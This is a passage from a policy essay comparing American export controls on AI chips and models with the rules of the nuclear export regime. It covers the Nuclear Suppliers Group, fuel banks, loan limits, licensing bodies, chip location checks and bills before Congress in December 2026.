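The best open-weight models are Chinese. Sebastian Raschka calculated in December 2026 that the leading one was about three months behind the best closed models. The gap is wider in cybersecurity, the field that prompted the June order. In July, British and American government testers had the Chinese model Kimi K3 attack a simulated company network that took 32 steps to penetrate. It reached step 17 on average, while the leading American models reached 28.5. A country relying on open models would therefore have weaker tools for defending itself against cyberattacks.

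Open weights also carry political risk. In July, Washington was reportedly considering limits on Chinese open models, and Beijing could stop its companies from publishing new ones. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of lawfully downloaded weights, because neither Washington nor Beijing can recall them.

### Building data centres

Rich countries can build data centres, but it takes years, mainly because of the power supply. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of electricity, according to Woodward and Rogoyski. Five European gigafactories would together hold about 500,000 chips, while the American company SpaceXAI has some 550,000 at a single site. European industry also pays roughly twice as much for electricity as American industry.

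Owning a data centre does not remove a country's dependence on American chips. The Center for a New American Security found that about 70 per cent of the national AI projects it tracked had a foreign partner, usually an American one. It concluded that countries building data centres to avoid relying on American cloud companies mostly come to rely on another American product instead.

Having their own chips still helps these countries, because installed chips, unlike a cloud account, keep working after a cut-off. A country with a reserve of Nvidia chips can run its hospitals and ministries on them for several years while it looks for replacements. South Korea's 260,000 chips would be a large reserve once installed, but the few thousand in Britain's and Japan's main public machines would meet little of the need.

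### Training frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that only the United States and China can train models at the frontier. They cite estimates that the cost of a final training run has multiplied by about 3.5 each year since 2020 and could reach $1 billion to $3 billion by late 2027.

Newer evidence suggests that hardware is a smaller obstacle than it had seemed. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in December 2026 that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. He added that outsiders had usually overestimated the figure. Most of that year's Claude models would therefore have fallen below the diffusion rule's threshold for controlling weights.

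An H200 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in practice. At that lower rate, a run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 2.9 million chip-days. One European gigafactory could finish it in a month, and the 50,000 chips planned for public use in South Korea could finish it in at most about two months. Japan's main public machine would need about sixteen months. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $175 million, less than any of the programmes in the table.

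A successful final run comes after many experiments, however, and Kaplan still calls computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Developers also need researchers who know which experiments to try, and the leading companies pay them extremely well. Mistral, the strongest European developer, still trails its American rivals, though it was reportedly seeking to raise $3.5 billion. Europe, Japan or South Korea could realistically aim for a model some months behind the best, which would cover most ordinary uses. Sandra Wachter of the University of Oxford doubts that closing the last few percentage points of the gap would justify the cost, and prefers smaller models that need less electricity.

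India is already working on that smaller scale. Its government supports Sarvam, a company that trains models on Indian languages for use in services such as health and education. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that adapting an existing open model to a national language costs under $10 million.

### Making the chips

No country, including the United States, can make advanced AI chips alone. Japan has come closest to trying, through the state-backed company Rapidus, which plans to mass-produce very advanced chips from 2027 using manufacturing technology from the American company IBM. South Korean start-ups such as Rebellions and FuriosaAI design chips for running models, but the American rules that cover chips made in Taiwan can also apply to theirs, and the November rule did not change this.

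Some allies have leverage of their own. The Netherlands has ASML's lithography machines, South Korea makes most of the high-bandwidth memory that Nvidia needs, and Japan supplies materials for stacking that memory. If the United States cut off any of these countries completely, it would put Nvidia's production at risk. Washington has recognised this by bringing Japan and South Korea into Pax Silica, its alliance for secure chip supply chains. Brazil supplies none of these inputs, so it has much less to bargain with when it applies for a licence under the November rule.

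## Rules that keep safety conditions apart from commercial aims

If a chip licence depended only on how dangerous the sale was, it would not matter that Brazil has little to offer Washington in return. Nuclear suppliers have tried for fifty years to write rules that keep commercial aims out of such decisions. They have agreed on common safety conditions, limited the cheap loans they offer with reactors, and stored uranium for buyers who lose their supply.

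### Common conditions for nuclear exports

A supplier that insists on inspections may lose the order to a competitor that does not. Suppose two countries bid for a reactor contract worth $400 million in profit. If both require inspections, each has an even chance of winning and can expect $200 million. If only one drops the requirement, it wins the contract. If both drop it, each can again expect $200 million, but the buyer escapes inspections. Each country therefore does better by dropping the requirement, whatever the other does. An agreement to keep it costs the two suppliers nothing, as long as no third country takes the order.

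The Nuclear Suppliers Group began as an agreement of this kind. Seven governments, including the United States, the Soviet Union, France and West Germany, started meeting in London in 1975 and published their guidelines through the IAEA in 1978. They drew up a "trigger list" of reactors, fuel and equipment that they would export only under IAEA safeguards and only if the buyer promised not to make explosives. In 1992, after inspectors learned how much Iraq had bought from ordinary industrial companies for its secret weapons programme, the group added a second list of goods that have both nuclear and other uses. A member that refuses to sell one of these goods tells the others, and they consult it before making essentially the same sale. This reduces the fear Hermes expressed in 1975 that a competitor would step in as soon as his country held back.

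The group made full-scope safeguards a condition of supply in 1992. It also grew less exclusive. Brazil, which had asked unsuccessfully to join the London meetings, became a member in 1996.

The guidelines are voluntary, however, and each government decides how they apply to its own sales. In 2001 Russia shipped fuel to India's Tarapur reactors under an exception meant for safety emergencies, although nearly every other member thought this broke the guidelines. China joined in 2004 and later agreed to build two more reactors in Pakistan, which does not accept full-scope safeguards. China argued that an older agreement covered the reactors, and neither it nor Russia was penalized.

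### The exception for India

In September 2008 the group, which then had 45 members, exempted India from the requirement of full-scope safeguards. The decision needed consensus, and Austria, Ireland and New Zealand held out until heavy American lobbying persuaded them in the last days. India promised to separate its civil nuclear plants from its military ones, to put 14 of its 22 power reactors under IAEA safeguards, and to continue its moratorium on nuclear tests. It kept its weapons and did not open the other eight reactors to inspection.

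The exception also had a commercial side. India gave Washington a letter of intent to buy American reactors totaling at least 10,000 megawatts. American officials cited the letter when they asked Congress to approve the agreement, but India never placed the orders.

The group had named India instead of publishing criteria that any country could meet. When Pakistan asked for the same treatment, members had no agreed standard for explaining why India qualified and Pakistan did not. They had good reasons to treat the two differently, above all the smuggling network that A. Q. Khan ran from Pakistan, but a published standard would have let outsiders check whether those reasons had decided the matter.

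### Limits on cheap loans

Governments also compete by lending foreign customers the money to buy from their companies. Russia lent Egypt $25 billion for its reactors at 3 per cent interest, repayable over 22 years. If Egypt would otherwise have paid 7 per cent, and repays in equal yearly amounts, its repayments are worth about $17.4 billion at the start of the period. The loan is then equivalent to a gift of about $7.6 billion, which is more than most safety conditions would cost a buyer.

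In 1984 the main Western exporters agreed to limit the loans they offered buyers of nuclear power stations, under an arrangement run by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Buyers had to pay at least 15 per cent in advance and repay the rest within 15 years, and lenders had to charge a minimum interest rate. Members later lengthened the repayment period. The limits stopped members from outbidding one another with public money.

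Limits on the loans that governments offer reactor buyers help safety only indirectly. When every bidder offers similar loans, a government with strict safety conditions is less likely to lose a sale to a richer one. But a supplier that cannot offer a cheaper loan may add another inducement, such as the enrichment and reprocessing plants that West Germany included in its deal with Brazil. Loan limits therefore work best alongside common safety conditions. Their main weakness is that neither Russia nor China takes part, and Russia now uses loans more aggressively than any other reactor seller.

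### Fuel banks

Common conditions deal with a supplier's motives, while fuel banks address its reliability by promising uranium to a buyer whose supplier fails to deliver. Timbie's *Preventing the Spread of Enrichment and Reprocessing* traces the idea to INFCE, the study Carter launched in 1977. The IAEA's board approved a bank in 2010, and it opened in Kazakhstan in October 2019.

The bank holds 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, in the chemical form that fuel makers use as raw material. The IAEA says this is enough for one full load of a 1,000-megawatt reactor, or three of the partial reloads it normally needs. A country with ten such reactors, each needing one reload a year, would use it up in under four months. The bank's funding came from donors including the United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates and the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American foundation, and was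 meant to cover twenty years of operation, according to The Times of Central Asia.

A country can buy from the IAEA's fuel bank only if exceptional circumstances have interrupted its supply and it cannot get fuel on the market or elsewhere. It must have a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force, and the IAEA's board must not be considering any safeguards problem there. The IAEA requires that the bank not distort the commercial market. Russia keeps a similar reserve at Angarsk in Siberia, and the United States has its own. Britain led a scheme under which governments promise not to interrupt commercial enrichment contracts.

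The plant that hosts the bank in Kazakhstan said that no country had asked for uranium from the bank since it opened, according to The Astana Times' *IAEA Low-Enriched Uranium Bank Stores 90 Tons of Nuclear Fuel*. The lack of requests does not by itself mean the bank has failed, since a 2010 IAEA memo quoted in Arms Control Today described it as "designed to be used rarely". But buyers had also shown little enthusiasm for the idea before the bank opened.

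Their main reason was that the ordinary market already protected them. Timbie, a State Department adviser on arms control, thought the market was a reliable and economical source of enriched uranium. If a utility can buy from three suppliers, each with an independent 5 per cent chance of failing in a given year, all three fail together about once in 8,000 years. A joint embargo by several governments is more likely, but a country under one may well have a safeguards dispute that also bars it from the bank. The bank is most useful to a country with one supplier and a clean safeguards record, and few countries fit that description.

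The bank also stores uranium, which a factory still has to turn into fuel assemblies made for a particular reactor. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several European utilities with Russian-designed reactors wanted to stop buying Russian fuel. The bank's uranium would not have solved their problem, because they needed a company that could make the right assemblies. Westinghouse and others have been supplying these assemblies.

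Buyers were also suspicious of what suppliers wanted in return. In 2006, six supplier countries proposed reserving assured fuel for countries that had chosen not to enrich uranium. South Africa, Brazil and Argentina objected that this would restrict their rights under Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA dropped the requirement, so a country can use the bank without giving up enrichment. Timbie had already pointed out that a benefit reserved for countries that refrain is a stronger incentive, but that many of the countries it is meant to influence oppose it. The IAEA chose the weaker incentive, and no country is known to have given up an enrichment plan because of the bank.

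### Rewarding restraint

Some specialists would use commercial benefits to promote safety instead of keeping the two apart. Timbie wanted suppliers to offer countries without enrichment or reprocessing a package of assured fuel, help with financing and regulation, and eventually the removal of their used fuel. This approach fits Rebecca Davis Gibbons's finding that generous supply helped Washington win support for nonproliferation rules.

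Rewarding customers that do not enrich uranium raises the risk of a cut-off they will tolerate before building their own supply. In the earlier example, independence cost an extra $50 million a year, and it became worthwhile once the yearly chance of a cut-off passed 5 per cent. A yearly discount of $50 million for these customers would double the cost of independence and raise that threshold to 10 per cent.

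Suppliers have offered energy aid to opponents as well as allies in exchange for nuclear restraint. In 1994 the United States agreed to arrange two power reactors for North Korea and supply 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. In return, North Korea froze its plutonium plants under IAEA monitoring. The freeze lasted until late 2002, when the agreement collapsed after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. By then the reactors were years behind schedule. The deal delayed the plutonium route to a bomb for eight years but did not end North Korea's weapons programme.

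Rewards can also waste money. If a supplier pays twenty countries $30 million a year each, and only two of them would otherwise have built a plant, it spends $300 million a year for each plant it prevents. Paying only the two likeliest builders would be cheaper, but it would encourage other countries to start a programme so they could be paid to stop. Rewards also have little effect on a government that wants weapons. Timbie notes that the European Union offered Iran assured fuel and much more, but Iran did not change course.

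When a supplier pays a buyer to accept a safety condition, as with the discount for customers that do not enrich, the condition stays in force and the supplier has reason to spend the money only where restraint is worth having. If the supplier instead charges the buyer to escape the condition, as happened with the 15 per cent share of H20 revenue, the condition lapses and the supplier earns more with every exception it grants.

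Some bargains are harder to classify. India accepted inspections in return for nuclear trade, which rewarded restraint, but its letter of intent to buy American reactors looks like payment for the exception. The UAE met security conditions but also had to promise investment. The investment requirement did not remove a safeguard, so it harmed safety less than the H20 deal did, but it made a compliant buyer pay for permission that its compliance should have earned. One test is whether the supplier would have granted the same permission, on the same safety terms, without the money.

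### Thresholds that start from risk

The simplest rule for AI compute is for the government to publish technical limits and apply them to everyone. BIS already does so for chip performance. Companies design around the limits, as Nvidia did, and a fixed number becomes outdated as chips and algorithms improve. But a published limit lets buyers predict how they will be treated, as the old queue for enrichment did.

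The performance ceiling and volume cap in the January 2026 rule were public but had little to do with danger. A limit based on risk would start from what a buyer could do with the chips. A training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 2.9 million chip-days on H200s, so a buyer needs about 97,000 of them to finish it in a month. The cap of about 850,000 chips would have allowed China to carry out nearly nine such runs at once. If the government considered runs of that size dangerous, it would have set a much lower cap, and if it did not, it could have allowed the sales without one.

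Setting such a limit is difficult because experts disagree about how much computing power makes a model dangerous, and many of 2026's leading models used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Officials would have to publish an estimate and revise it regularly, but this would at least give critics a specific number to dispute.

### No payment for permission

Congress adopted this principle in 2018, when it barred fees for export licences, but the tariff on H200s got round the ban. To close that gap, Congress would have to forbid any charge on goods that an exporter imports only to qualify for a licence. It would also have to stop officials from considering a buyer's investments in the United States when deciding on a licence.

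The lost revenue would be small, but the diplomatic loss could be larger, because the president could no longer offer chips in exchange for something like a supply of magnets. A narrow exception could let BIS charge a buyer for the cost of inspecting it, since that charge pays for the safeguard. The 2018 law forbids even that, so inspections depend on the bureau's budget.

### Who decides on licences

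Separating the officials who license exports from those who negotiate trade would make it harder to use safety controls in bargaining. The two groups can be close. BIS says the Treasury Department helped write the November 2026 rule, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had led the trade talks with China in 2025. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reported that Senate Democrats held a news conference in September 2026 to press Trump about his meeting with Xi, while the two parties argued over chip controls.

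The nuclear trade has a separate licensing body, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In May 1980 it unanimously refused to license fuel for Tarapur because India would not accept full-scope safeguards. President Carter overruled it for diplomatic reasons. The House of Representatives voted to block the shipment, but the Senate let it go ahead by two votes. Having a separate regulator did not keep diplomacy out of the decision, but it forced the president to overrule a public finding under his own name and defend himself in Congress. No president has had to do that for a chip licence.

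An independent chip regulator would need access to intelligence about smugglers and military buyers, and it would be slower than a department acting on the president's orders. Congress is considering a lighter alternative, the AI Overwatch Act. The bill, by the Republican senator Jim Banks, would give legislators 30 days to block some chip licences, much as they can block large arms sales.

Allied governments could share the decision too, as Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement proposes and as Urenco's three governments already do through their vetoes. Sharing the decision makes it much harder for one government to sell an exception. The Netherlands and Japan would have gained nothing from a 25 per cent payment to the American Treasury, so they would have approved the H200 sales only if they thought them safe or wanted something else in return.

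Shared decisions are slow, and a large group may include a country that blocks everything. The Wassenaar Arrangement, through which 42 countries coordinate export controls on arms and sensitive technology, works by consensus and includes Russia. A chip group would have to be small, which is possible because few countries make chipmaking equipment. But the other members would have a say over American companies' sales, and Washington has shown little interest in that. The MATCH Act, another bill before Congress, would give partner countries 150 days to align their controls on this equipment with American ones. If they don't, it would restrict what ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron sell to China. American toolmakers already face similar limits, so the bill would treat suppliers more equally, but it would do so by threatening the allies and would give them no vote.

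### Contracts, notice and guaranteed supply

Even a sincere supplier needs rules that make it reliable. One such rule would protect existing contracts, as Canada and the United States failed to do with uranium in the 1970s. The November 2026 rule gave some protection by allowing 90 days for data centres with large Chinese customers and letting shipments already on their way finish by 21 December. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that the chip research firm SemiAnalysis has counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule.

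A stronger version would let a contract run for a fixed period unless the government had evidence against that buyer. The danger would continue during that period. This is a serious objection for rented computing power, because ending a rental stops the dangerous use at once, while new conditions on chips already delivered may achieve little. A government could instead interrupt the contract and compensate a buyer that had broken no rule. That would shift some of the cost to the officials who impose the restriction, who now bear almost none of it because chipmakers and their customers lose the business.

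Buyers could plan more easily if they had notice of new rules and a way to appeal decisions. American law exempts export controls from the usual duty to consult the public before making a rule, and from most court review of agency decisions. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS will take comments on the November rule until 19 January 2027, two months after it took effect. A company can appeal if BIS refuses it a licence, but the appeal goes to the under secretary who heads the bureau.

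Advance notice gives buyers time to stock up before a control begins, and it would have defeated the purpose of the June order against Anthropic's models if the danger had been urgent. Emergency orders could instead take effect immediately but lapse after 30 days unless the government publishes its reasons. This rule would not have shortened the June order, which lasted about eighteen days, but foreign customers would have known that they would get either the models or an explanation within a month.

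Supply guarantees go further, since the supplier commits to deliver to buyers that follow the rules. BIS took a step towards this in 2024 with a programme that lets approved foreign data centres receive chips without a separate licence for each shipment. Hendrycks and his colleagues proposed similar exemptions for companies with good records. Timbie explains that most governments supplying nuclear fuel could not guarantee every future delivery, because their own laws could change during the decades that a reactor runs. He suggested long-term licences covering several reloads or even a reactor's whole life. For AI chips, a comparable licence could cover a data centre's first chips and the planned replacements.

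A supply guarantee is easy to give when supplies are plentiful and hard to keep when they are scarce, as the AEC found in 1974. A chip guarantee would also need a rule for shortages, such as filling orders by date of application, which would sometimes make American buyers wait. The January rule instead put American orders first. Governments could not copy the fuel bank by storing chips, because chips lose their value too quickly, but they could agree to lend each other time on working data centres.

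### Checking where chips are

All these rules would work better if officials could see what happens to chips after delivery. A government that can verify a buyer's behaviour has less reason to refuse the sale, or to restrict a whole country because some of its companies smuggle.

One method of locating a chip measures how quickly it answers a message. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond. If a trusted computer in Singapore sends a question and receives the answer within 4 milliseconds, the signal has travelled at most 800 kilometres, so the chip is within 400 kilometres. A chip in Shanghai, some 3,800 kilometres away, would need at least 38 milliseconds. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem nearer. The chip must also sign its answer with a secret key, so that another machine cannot reply in its place.

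The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require a check of this general kind for advanced chips sent abroad. It would allow location signals, inspections of data centres or statements by companies, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group that includes Nvidia, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat who supports the bill, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that chip tracking was feasible. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, though Nvidia's conduct supports him. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that on 30 November Nvidia said it would require foreign companies that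 rent out its chips to install software that can track processors for American audits.

The text of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March 2026 allows "periodic" inspections. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, the blogger Laiba Rehman, who has no legal training, rightly objects that an operator can prepare for these by moving chips back. Unannounced random checks are much stronger. If an operator has secretly sold 5 per cent of its chips, an inspector who looks for 60 chosen at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing (1 − 0.95⁶⁰). Rehman also criticises the deadline, since the Commerce Department would have up to a year to impose the requirement.

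Location checks cannot show who is renting a chip or for what purpose. A Malaysian data centre could keep every chip in place and still train a model for a military laboratory. Checking how chips are used would require records of large computing jobs or the customers behind them, and customers would worry that those records exposed their secrets to a foreign government. Buyers would also suspect that a tracking mechanism could switch their chips off. A supplier could reduce that fear by letting outsiders examine the mechanism and confirm that it only reports location.

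### What Congress was about to decide

Three of these bills were close to becoming law in early December 2026 as parts of the defence bill that Congress has passed every year for more than half a century. Senators had added them in July, and *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) describes the Chinese government's protest. On 3 December Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed the chip measures, according to *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (Political Wire, 2026). Faisal reports that his was the last approval needed to include them. Congress had not yet voted on the final text.

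| Measure | What it does or would do | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Export Control Reform Act | Bars fees for export licences | Law since 2018 |
| AI Overwatch Act | Bans sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, limits remote access, and gives Congress 30 days to block other licences | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Chip Security Act | Requires location or inventory checks on advanced chips sent abroad | Agreed for the defence bill |
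| MATCH Act | Restricts sales and servicing of ASML and Tokyo Electron equipment in China, after 150 days for partners to align | Agreed for the defence bill |
| Gain AI Act | Would have put American chip buyers ahead of Chinese ones | Dropped from the previous year's defence bill after Nvidia lobbied against it |

The AI Overwatch Act would make a ban on Blackwell sales much harder to trade away, since a president could not lift it at a summit. But an 18-month ban fits the aim of staying a generation ahead better than the aim of preventing misuse, because a chip is no safer after 18 months. None of the three bills, as Faisal describes them, would forbid payments for licences, protect existing contracts or guarantee supply to anyone. Congress was about to make the controls stricter and somewhat harder to trade away, but the bills offered little to reassure allied buyers.

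### Three questions to ask about a control

An outsider can judge whether a control is mainly about safety by asking three questions:

- Does it bind the supplier's own firms? A government that exempts its own companies may be protecting their market.
- Can money or diplomacy lift it? A real danger remains after the buyer has paid.
- Do its limits track risk? They should be strictest where the possible harm is greatest.

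The questions concern motive, so a control can pass them all and still make a supplier unreliable. The June order against Anthropic's models does well on all three, yet it cut off every foreign customer without warning. Buyers therefore have to judge notice, contract terms and guarantees separately.

| Question | H200 rule, January 2026 | Remote-access rule, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Does it bind the supplier's own firms? | Mostly. Nvidia and AMD need licences, but American buyers get priority | Partly. American operators also need a licence to serve large Chinese customers, but American-owned buyers are exempt in the five listed countries |
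| Can money or diplomacy lift it? | Yes. Approval followed a summit and came with a 25 per cent tariff | No known case, though the UAE gained licence-free chips partly by investing |
| Do its limits track risk? | Partly. It bars military users, but the cap follows American sales | Partly. It counts computing power supplied to Chinese companies, but exempts recommendation systems |

The H200 rule does worst on payment, and removing the tariff would not fully fix it, because the cap would still be tied to American sales. The November rule needs smaller changes. If BIS published the checks a Malaysian or Brazilian data centre must pass, and gave any operator that passed them the same exemption as American-owned buyers, the rule would be just as strict on smuggling as it is now and much harder to mistake for protection of American cloud companies.
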